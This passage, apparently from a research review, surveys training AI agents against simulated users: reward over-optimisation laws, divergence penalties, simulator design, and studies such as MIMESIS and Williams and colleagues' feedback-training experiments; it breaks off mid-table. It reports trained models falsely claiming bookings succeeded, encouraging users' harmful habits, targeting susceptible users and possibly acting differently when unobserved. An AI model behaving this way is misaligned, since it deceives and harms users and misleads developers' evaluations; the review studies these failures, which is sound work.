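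Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in value, because under such errors value always rises with the score. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxies had learned from.

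Those experiments used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with newer methods that train a model directly on preferences, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning still fitted. The paper measured value by how often GPT-4 preferred the results.

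The 2022 study didn't find a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about ln M, moving further from the starting agent brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8. The developer can then allow about twice the divergence, but the attainable gain rises by only about 41%.

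Aouad and colleagues ran their tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula using the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, and one using ln M itself explained 99.0%. Returns clearly diminish, but these fits are too close to show exactly how fast. The researchers only selected or reweighted existing replies, and did not train an agent or ask people for preferences.

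None of these scaling experiments includes a user who replies. With a simulated user, errors can also build up from one message to the next, as the coupling bound for conversations allows. Developers therefore can't use the formulas to decide when to stop training with a simulated user, but the formulas do give them reason not to assume that a rising score means rising value.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting agent

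Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by penalising an agent for changing too much. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(trained agent ‖ starting agent)

A larger τ keeps the agent closer to its starting point, where the reward is more likely to be accurate. In the cancellation example, suppose the starting agent makes the false report in 1% of conversations and otherwise works honestly. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the false report by exp[(0.9 − 0.69)/τ]. The agent then makes the false report in about 8% of conversations with τ = 0.1, 40% with τ = 0.05, and 99.7% with τ = 0.02.

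The penalty limits the false report, but it would limit a real improvement with the same advantage in approval just as much. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. Some developers leave the penalty out, as in *LOGIGEN*.

The KL penalty can fail when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one reply in a million mistakenly gets a score of 1,000. If the agent learns to give this reply once in a thousand conversations, its average score rises by about 1, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 0.5. Capping the reward prevents this failure, but it doesn't prevent the false report, whose reward never exceeds 1.

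Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with real value in the situations that the starting agent encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising this proxy produces an agent that is worse than the starting one. To prevent it, they penalise the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(c)² / μ₀(c) − 1

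Here μ₀(*c*) is how often the starting agent encounters situation *c*, and μ(*c*) is how often the trained agent does. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward's error in the starting agent's situations, training can raise the average error by at most σ√χ². Limiting χ² therefore limits how much more the reward can overstate value after training.

This penalty is especially severe for behaviour that used to be rare, where a developer has the least evidence that the simulator is accurate. Raising a behaviour from 1% of conversations to 50% produces about 8 times as much KL divergence as raising one from 30% to 60%, but 57 times as much chi-squared divergence.

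Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its choice of actions. In a conversation, a slight change in the agent's wording might lead the simulated user to behave quite differently, but a penalty on the wording alone would barely increase. Their method gave better real results than the usual penalty in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and language-model training. They did not test it with simulated users.

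### Human raters make mistakes too

People's approval is also only a proxy for value. Gao and colleagues point to a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A real customer who can't see the booking might believe an agent that falsely says "it is done", and a simulator that copied this customer perfectly would reward the same lie.

But a simulator usually adds its own mistakes to those of the people it imitates. Suppose human ratings have an error variance of 1, as in the best-of-100 example, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same variance. The winning reply's expected value falls from 1.77 to 1.45, while its expected score rises from 3.55 to 4.34.

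People's mistakes are also harder to exploit when they differ from person to person. If a phrase persuades every copy of a simulator but only one person in ten, the agent gains ten times as much from using it in simulation. A frozen simulator also doesn't learn from earlier attempts, so the agent can try the phrase millions of times without it becoming less effective.

### Building a simulator for the agent that will exploit it

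Developers normally train a simulator to predict recorded users as accurately as possible on average. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong goal. A simulator could be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one situation that an agent learns to reach again and again. They propose choosing the simulator û that solves

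min over û, max over π, of |V(π, people) − V(π, û)|

V is the average reward that an agent with policy π earns. The inner step finds the agent whose reward the simulator gets most wrong, and the outer step chooses the simulator for which this worst error is smallest.

In the example below, an airline's old agent refused ticket changes outright in 49% of cases, offered to rebook in 50% and promised an exception in 1%.

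| Agent's reply | Real approval | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Offer to rebook | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Promise an exception | 20% | 90% | 30% |

On the old agent's conversations, simulator A is off by 0.7 points on average and simulator B by 8, so the usual method would choose A. But an agent trained with A learns to promise exceptions, and only 20% of real customers approve, while an agent trained with B learns to offer rebooking, and 70% approve.

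A small worst-case error also limits how far the trained agent can fall short of the best one. If the simulator misjudges every agent by at most ε, the agent with the highest simulated score is at most 2ε worse than the best possible agent. The gap can reach 2ε when the simulator overrates the chosen agent by ε and underrates the best one by ε.

Dann and colleagues train an adversary to find the simulator's worst errors. The adversary's reward is the simulator's error, so it learns to reach situations that the simulator predicts badly. The developer collects real data in those situations, retrains the simulator and repeats. The guarantee requires data from every kind of situation that a trained agent might reach.

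On five simulated physics tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where dynamics change sharply. On the pendulum task, error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, although average error overall rose from 0.055 to 0.076. In a separate test on four control tasks, agents trained entirely in its simulators did nearly as well as possible in the real environment, while agents trained in conventionally built simulators failed on three of the four.

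The method would be much harder to use with people. In that test, the method needed a million steps of data from the real environment. For simulated users, the equivalent data would come from real customers talking to an adversary that deliberately steers conversations somewhere unpredictable. Dann and colleagues leave tests with language models to future work.

They also describe a version for reward models in which the agent being trained serves as the adversary. The developer trains the agent against the current reward model, asks people to correct its latest behaviour, adds the corrections to the data and repeats the process. Gao and colleagues had estimated the benefit of fresh feedback in 2022. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing training into *k* rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so each doubling of *k* adds the same amount.

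## How trained agents fare with other simulators and with people

A simulator's *downstream utility* is how well an agent trained with it performs with real people, such as an airline's customers. The agent's score with its own training simulator doesn't measure this, because training raises that score over thousands of conversations by any means that works. Some of those means, such as asking for a missing date, also work with people, but others may work only because this simulated customer never loses patience. Testing the agent with several other simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, claims about people still need to be checked with people.

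### One assistant, four training users

Suh and colleagues measured downstream utility directly. They trained copies of one small assistant, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with different simulated users, and kept the judge models, the scoring rules and the training algorithm the same. Every simulator started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and each training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations. The main comparison has four kinds of user:

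- The plain role-played user writes every message from a prompt, which tells it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
- The role-played user with real openings starts with a WildChat user's first message and improvises the rest.
- The role-played user with personas also starts with a real message, but in most conversations a randomly chosen description makes it, for example, impatient, careless at typing or prone to side questions.
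- The fine-tuned user starts with a real message, and a model trained on WildChat users' messages writes the rest.

Then 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each used two of three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained with the plain role-played user and the one trained with the fine-tuned user. For at least five turns, they compared the two replies side by side and continued from the one they thought was better. They didn't know which assistant had written which reply.

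Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, which includes 50%, so the result does not show a preference for either assistant. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-played user 57.3% of the time. Both intervals lie entirely above 50%.

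Training raised one assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulator used to train it, but people found it no better than the untrained assistant. A developer who looked only at the simulator scores would have concluded that training was a great success.

Participants' comments suggest that the two trained assistants had learned different styles. Participants liked the role-play-trained assistant's complete drafts and tidy structure but often found its replies stiff and full of bullet points. They described the other trained assistant as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found its replies too long or too literary. Some preferred the untrained assistant because it was brief.

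The human study has a confound. The fine-tuned user started from real messages and the plain role-played user didn't, so the 57.3% reflects both better openings and better follow-ups. Participants never tried the assistants trained with the two improved role-played users. They continued from whichever reply they had picked, so each assistant was often replying in a conversation that the other had steered. The study therefore shows which assistant writes better replies, but not which would handle a whole conversation better on its own.

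### Changing the simulated user

Testing every trained assistant with every simulator is much cheaper than recruiting people. Suh and colleagues also added a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, that had not been used to train any of the assistants. In the table, each row is a user at test time and each column is an assistant. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because some users are easier to serve than others.

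| User at test time | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | With real openings | With personas | With fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

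The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did at least as well as the others in every test. It matched the assistant trained with the plain role-played user even when both were tested with that user, so training with a more demanding user did not hurt its performance with an easier one. The assistant trained with the role-played user fell almost 10 points behind when tested with more demanding users.

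Tests with other simulated users ranked the assistants in roughly the same order as people did, so they are useful for screening. But they overrated the assistant trained with the plain role-played user. It gained 12 points over the untrained assistant with both fine-tuned users, while people saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the same two judge models supplied the training reward and scored these tests, so changing the simulated user couldn't reveal whether an assistant had just learned to score well with those judges.

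### Tests with other judges

The test on WildBench, a benchmark made from 1,024 real WildChat conversations, also uses three judge models that played no part in training. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. The judges then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements for that conversation. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more of the requirements.

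| User during training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32B model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |

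Real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the plain role-played user and the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned one, so they may also explain a good part of the difference that people noticed. Personas added little. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model that role-played the user with a newer one, of either 14 or 32 billion parameters, made no statistically significant difference to training results. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. For the fine-tuned user, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 56.8%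 of the time.

Perplexity, which measures how well a simulator predicts what people wrote, was of little use in predicting which simulators would train better assistants. It improved from 4.85 to 4.22 between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter simulators, with no clear benefit to the assistant. The next step did help the assistant, though perplexity improved only from 4.22 to 4.01. The differences between assistants could also be partly luck, because Suh and colleagues trained each one only once. Their margins of error account for the choice of test conversations but not for variation between training runs.

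The benefit depended on the kind of task. Compared with plain role-play, training with the fine-tuned user raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. It improved clarity and detail but not numerical accuracy or code correctness. The human study used only writing tasks, where the simulator helped most, so its 58.1% probably overstates the benefit for an assistant that mainly writes code.

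WildBench may also favour the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, since the benchmark and that simulated user both draw on WildChat. The human study's participants were not drawn from WildChat, so their preference for the same assistant is more persuasive.

### Longer conversations

Suh and colleagues also compared two assistants in conversations of different lengths. One was trained with the fine-tuned user and the other with the role-played user that had real openings. In tests with the role-played user, the gap between the assistants stayed about the same at every length, but with the fine-tuned user, both scored lower in longer conversations, and the role-play-trained assistant's score fell faster. The role-played user's follow-up messages are about as easy to answer at the fifth turn as at the second, so the training of that assistant included no conversations that were going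 badly.

Some of the decline may be because users who were still writing at the fifth turn had harder requests from the start. In the human study, the lead of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to grow with each turn, but the margins of error were wide because there were about 90 choices per turn for each pair of assistants.

These results are for small English-language assistants without tools, in conversations of up to five simulated turns. Suh and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned user simulator couldn't simply play the customer in τ-bench because it has trouble with long instructions, as UserLM does.

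### Predictable customers

An agent can exploit a simulator without flattering or deceiving it. Suppose a customer asks to move a flight to "later on Friday". Among real customers, 60% mean the afternoon and 40% mean the evening, but the simulated customer always means the afternoon. An agent that books the afternoon flight without asking is right every time in simulation and 60% of the time with people. An agent that asks first is right 95% of the time with both real and simulated customers, because some conversations go wrong. Training in simulation will teach the agent not to ask, since its success rate there is higher when it doesn't. The simulation's only fault is that its customers are all alike, since each one is believable and the reward checks the booking accurately.

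*LOGIGEN* trains agents with an accurate check of this kind while a language model plays the customer. To create the tasks, one model writes a business's rules and compiles them into the database, which rejects any forbidden change. Another model fills the database with situations one step from breaking a rule, such as a course with a single place left. A third finds an end state that the agent can reach without breaking the rules. This process produced more than 20,000 tasks in eight domains, from hotel bookings to insurance claims.

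The agent earns reward for each step that brings the database closer to the correct end state. If four entries are missing and a call adds one, the call earns about 0.25. An attempt to break a rule brings a fixed penalty. With this training, after a stage of imitating successful conversations, a 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate on τ²-bench rose from 40.7% to 79.5%. The agent hadn't trained on those tasks, but a language model plays the customer in τ²-bench too, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with human customers.

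### Training on predicted "love" reactions

A developer can also skip the simulated conversation and predict only the user's reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict whether a real user would give a chatbot's reply a "love" reaction, and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test, so training on the predicted reactions did transfer to real users.

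But the chatbot also used sign-offs such as "bye" much more often, probably because people give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, when both sides are saying goodbye. The predictor could learn to associate farewells with hearts, and the chatbot could then earn reward by saying farewell more often. A warm goodbye may even get a few more hearts from people, but it doesn't improve the answer before it. Counting real reactions wouldn't have exposed this problem, because they had gone up.

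### MIMESIS

In October 2026, Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported MIMESIS, a more ambitious attempt to build a simulator for training agents. They trained versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages.

MIMESIS first learns to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. Because the recorded messages come without the thoughts behind them, this training had the side effect of shortening a model's reasoning. On one test, the median length of reasoning before an answer fell from 540 words to 56, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%. The second stage therefore uses 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. From these, MIMESIS learns to write such a thought privately before each message.

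In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains it on 23 existing tests of simulating people and on a new task that teaches 13 kinds of difficult behaviour. Phan and colleagues had a language model find these in the annotated conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard that the user had never mentioned. Others include adding requirements after the agent has made progress and not answering its questions. MIMESIS acts out one of them as a customer talking to a support agent, or behaves normally in a third of the cases. A judge model gives scores for showing the behaviour (e), placing it at a suitable point (p), sounding natural (n) and staying consistent with the facts of the case (c), and the reward is

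r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The reward is halved if the simulated customer announces its behaviour, for instance by writing that it will now act frustrated. Consistency has the lowest weight, so a customer that scores 1 for everything else and 0 for consistency still earns 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward can hide a broken constraint.

The finished simulator can exaggerate the persona it is given. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then supplied them. The larger MIMESIS repeatedly refused to give them and finally asked for a transfer.

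In another comparison, MIMESIS behaved more like the real user than the leading assistant models did, but in a way that may be less useful for training. A chatbot had told an English learner that it was adding missing commas, but its corrections added none. The learner thanked it. MIMESIS also accepted the explanation, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 all pointed out the mistake. An agent trained with MIMESIS would get no complaint about this kind of error.

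### Nine unfamiliar simulators

Phan and colleagues froze the larger MIMESIS and used it as the simulated user to train an 8-billion-parameter agent in five environments. They trained another copy of the agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both agents with nine simulated users that had not been used to train either one, in those five environments and three new ones. The average score was 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 for the one trained with MIMESIS, which did better with each of the nine users.

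A third agent, also trained with MIMESIS, received coaching. After each reply, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent rereads the reply with the note, and training makes the agent more likely to use the words to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the agent did without the note. The agent never sees private thoughts or notes while talking, so it can work without them after training. Coaching raised the average to 31.1.

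The table averages the published scores over the test users to show where the gains came from. The persuasion row leaves out one user, and internet search is the only task that was new to the agents.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Travel | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
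| TurtleGym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Persuasion | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| Search | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |

In customer service, where a lifelike customer should matter a great deal, replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS added 1.4 points, or about two more successes in 165 tasks, and coaching removed most of that gain. The big improvement was in FunctionGym. In persuasion, where the reward is how far the simulated user changes its mind, training with MIMESIS left the agent's performance unchanged, while training with GPT-5.5 made it worse. The average supports the claim that MIMESIS is a better training partner overall, but it is little evidence of whether MIMESIS is more useful as a simulated customer.

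The ninth user in the persuasion test, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the target of persuasion and returned nothing on any of 672 turns. The test replaced each missing reply with a stock sentence and gave the agent a score of zero. Phan and colleagues flag those zeros as simulator failures, but in a training run that nobody inspected, they would have looked like poor performance by the agent.

No people talked to any of these agents, so Phan and colleagues write that transfer to human users remains untested. They add that simulators from different companies may share the same biases. Testing with people matters because Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant also kept much of its gain with an unfamiliar simulator but did not impress human users.

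### A human success rate from another agent

Phan and colleagues also argue that tasks are about as difficult with MIMESIS as with people. They report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of τ-bench's tasks with real users and 82.4–84.4% when leading assistant models played the user. With MIMESIS and other purpose-built simulators, its completion rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users.

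Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% success rate in their earlier study with 451 people, but their agent ran on GPT-5.2. Phan and colleagues describe no new conversations with people, and their figures for human behaviour also match the earlier study's. They therefore appear to have reused that study's success rate for a different, newer agent.

If GPT-5.5 is better at these tasks, its success rate with people would be higher. Suppose it were 75%. The leading assistant models would then make the tasks too easy by 7 to 9 points instead of about 20, and a simulator that brought the agent down to 63.6% would make them too hard by 11. The refusal to give a ZIP code shows how a simulator could make a task too hard. The same doubt applies to MIMESIS's calibration error of 6.9 points, the lowest of any simulator in the comparison, because it uses the same human results. Having people repeat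 some of the tasks with the GPT-5.5 agent would resolve this doubt.

### When simulation worked

Training with role-played users has produced an assistant that people liked better. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to consider how a reply would affect the rest of the conversation. The paper estimated this effect by having a simulated user continue the conversation from each candidate reply. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

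This is hard to reconcile with the 50.6%, because Suh and colleagues took their role-play prompt, their judges' scoring rubric and the design of their human study from *CollabLLM*. Some differences between the studies might explain the conflict. In the prompt's slot for the user's full request or a reference answer, *CollabLLM* put a detailed task, while Suh and colleagues put a short summary of what the user wanted. *CollabLLM* also rewarded the quality of the finished work and penalised length, whereas Suh and colleagues rewarded only a judge's impression of the conversation. The two studies also started from different models. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so Suh and colleagues' result doesn't show that role-played users can't train a useful assistant.

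Training with simulated people also succeeded in an earlier study that didn't involve chatbots. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had groups of people play an investment game. Players started with unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew and was then divided among them. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate people recorded playing under various rules, then used reinforcement learning to find a way of dividing the fund that would win the simulated players' votes. New groups of people tried the resulting rule, and a majority voted for it over the alternatives. It reduced the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed little.

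The successful cases used different kinds of simulators. Koster and colleagues and Suh and colleagues trained theirs on records of people, while *CollabLLM* used a prompt. In all of these cases, people faced much the same kind of task as the simulated users had, in a short interaction, and judged the result almost immediately. In the investment game, the policy could only divide money, so it had few ways to exploit a simulated player, far fewer than an agent that can write anything and use tools.

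The reward was also related to what people wanted in each case. Koster and colleagues optimised for votes and then counted votes. But love reactions were also something people would later supply, and rewarding them still led to unwanted goodbyes, so rewarding such a quantity isn't sufficient.

### Can an agent tell that the user is simulated?

An agent that could recognise simulated users might behave well with them and differently with people. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, a judge model could usually tell human conversations from simulated ones. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but the judge was right about 89% of the time when MIMESIS played the user, 92% with Claude Opus 5 and 99% with GPT-5.5. MIMESIS was the hardest to detect of the 13 simulators.

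That doesn't show that agents notice the difference during training. The judge was told to look for it and could read a whole conversation, while an agent is serving a customer and sees only what the customer has written so far. Phan and colleagues didn't test whether their agents recognised simulated users or treated them differently.

An agent could learn to lie to some customers and not others without forming any opinion about who is writing. Suppose simulated customers write in full, polite sentences and accept a false claim that a task is done, while curt customers elsewhere in the training data check. Reinforcement learning could then teach the agent to make false reports when customers write politely. The agent would be honest in a test with curt customers but lie to any real customer who wrote politely.

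Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant gained 20 points in simulation and none with people. It may save its best work for simulated users, or, more simply, it may have learned habits that suit role-played users and used them with everyone, though people didn't value them. Both explanations fit the result equally well. To test which is right, a developer could give the agent the same request in a simulated user's wording and in a real person's, keeping the facts and available tools the same. If the agent took more care with one wording than the other, it would be responding to clues about the user. If it behaved the same way with both, the problem would be what the simulator had rewarded.

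## Manipulation learned from accurately simulated weaknesses

Suppose an airline's agent tells a simulated customer that a cheap ticket is refundable when it isn't, and the customer approves. If real customers would have asked to see the fare rules, the simulated customer is too trusting, and a better simulator would fix the problem. But if real customers would have believed the agent too, the simulation is accurate, and a better simulator would reward the lie just as reliably.

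The gap between an agent's score and the good it does therefore has two parts:

score − benefit = (simulated approval − real approval) + (real approval − benefit)

Suppose 95% of simulated customers and 80% of real ones approve of the false answer, but only 10% end up with a ticket that suits them. The gap between simulated approval and suitable tickets is 85 points. A perfect simulator would remove the 15 points that come from simulator exploitation, in which an agent earns reward from quirks that people don't share. The other 70 points, which come from manipulation that works on people, would remain. The false answer would still earn more approval than an honest one that 60% of real customers like.

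### Approval now, approval later and interest

*Momentary approval* is a person's judgment at the end of a conversation. *Considered approval* is the judgment they would make after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them. Their *interest* is what makes them better off, whether or not they ever find out.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of shopping chatbots, describes a simulated customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wants the cheapest one that has them. The chatbot can see that the $950 and $770 machines have them, but the listing for the $584 machine doesn't include this information. One chatbot claimed that the $584 machine had them, and the customer happily chose it. The customer would no longer approve after discovering that the racks are fixed. Another chatbot claimed that only the $950 machine had adjustable racks. A customer who bought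 it would find that the racks adjust and would probably stay satisfied, without knowing they had overpaid by $180.

Telling the customer about all three machines would bring what they approve of after reflection closer to what is good for them. The two can still differ, since a gambler may know the odds exactly and still be grateful for encouragement to keep betting.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

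Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated momentary approval. Their models are now several generations old, but later work on this problem still builds on the experiment. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round it talked to simulated users, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings:

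- In therapy, users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft and like replies that endorse it. The model learned to encourage them. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid notice.
- In booking, the user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this. Users tended to mark the model down for admitting the error. It learned to report a successful booking, to talk the user out of the trip, or to go on asking questions as if nothing had happened.
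- In advice, the user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who go ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- In politics, the user asks a loaded question. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the user's view.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

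### A susceptible 2%

In those runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. They gave the model a short profile of each user, which for susceptible users mentioned traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

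The majority's good judgement doesn't prevent this if the model can tell users apart. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's approval by 40 points and lowers anyone else's by 40. Encouraging everyone changes average approval by

0.02 × 40 − 0.98 × 40 = −38.4 points

Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average rating by 0.8 points, and no other user's rating offsets the gain. GRPO would make the incentive stronger, because the difference within a susceptible user's group of conversations is the full 40 points. In a blog post about the experiment, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of such conversations matters more than their share. They point out that a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris.

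A model can learn to target susceptible users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In a version where half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to target people who liked red, and learned it faster than before. In another version, susceptible and other users opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

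Simulating the user population more accurately can therefore make manipulation worse. An agent can't practice finding susceptible users if the simulator plays only typical ones, but it can if the simulator reproduces the 2% who are susceptible, including how they write. Leaving these users out of training doesn't solve the problem, because the agent will meet them after release without having learned to treat them well.

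### Safeguards and tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In booking, it stopped the false reports of success, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, and the filter didn't flag this as harmful. In therapy, the filter flagged most of the harmful conversations and by the end was rejecting nearly all of them, yet the model still learned to produce them. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation from the borderline conversations that got through. If users rate mild encouragement above neutral advice, training can push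 the model towards extreme encouragement that appeared in none of the approved examples.

Standard tests did little to reveal the manipulation. Scores for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often barely changed after training, and they didn't change at all for the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users. The tests contain no signs that a user is susceptible, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores but left most of its harmful advice in place, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still dangerous. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from training.

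Newer tests measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers record how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change, because an attempt at manipulation can fail. Such a test could still miss a model that targets only 2% of users, since 200 participants would include about four such users.

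### Did the experiment build in its result?

These simulated users were easy to exploit because the researchers designed them that way. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky choices to lead to happier conversations. They also expect many people in therapy to prefer hard truths to validation. But they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it will, and they argue that only a few real users need to react as the simulated ones do. People like agreement, rate replies before the long-term effects appear, and can't see everything an agent does. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose.

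The reply is most convincing for bookings. Believing a false confirmation takes no special gullibility, and a tool that failed only occasionally would still give the agent some chances to learn to lie. The therapy result depends on more assumptions, namely that real susceptible people reward harmful encouragement as the simulated ones did, and that something the agent can read reveals their susceptibility. The 2% experiment shows that a model can learn to target them if both are true.

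No real users took part, because repeatedly releasing a manipulative model to collect their ratings would be expensive and possibly unethical. Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) as evidence from people. In that paper, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. Simulated users with personas lack that protection because their messages contain clues about who is rating.

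Companies also train on real users' reactions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes models as repeatedly trained on new batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 OpenAI disclosure about the risk that this makes them sycophantic.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether competition for an audience would have similar effects without deliberately gullible users. They had 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, read two versions of each message and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The researchers fine-tuned the writing model on the version that the majority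 chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts about both versions.

The table gives the results of the second method. A 50% win rate would mean training had made no difference to the audience. GPT-4o checked the sales messages for deceptive claims and the messages in the other two settings for figures that weren't in the source.

| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive claims or invented figures before | After |
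|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
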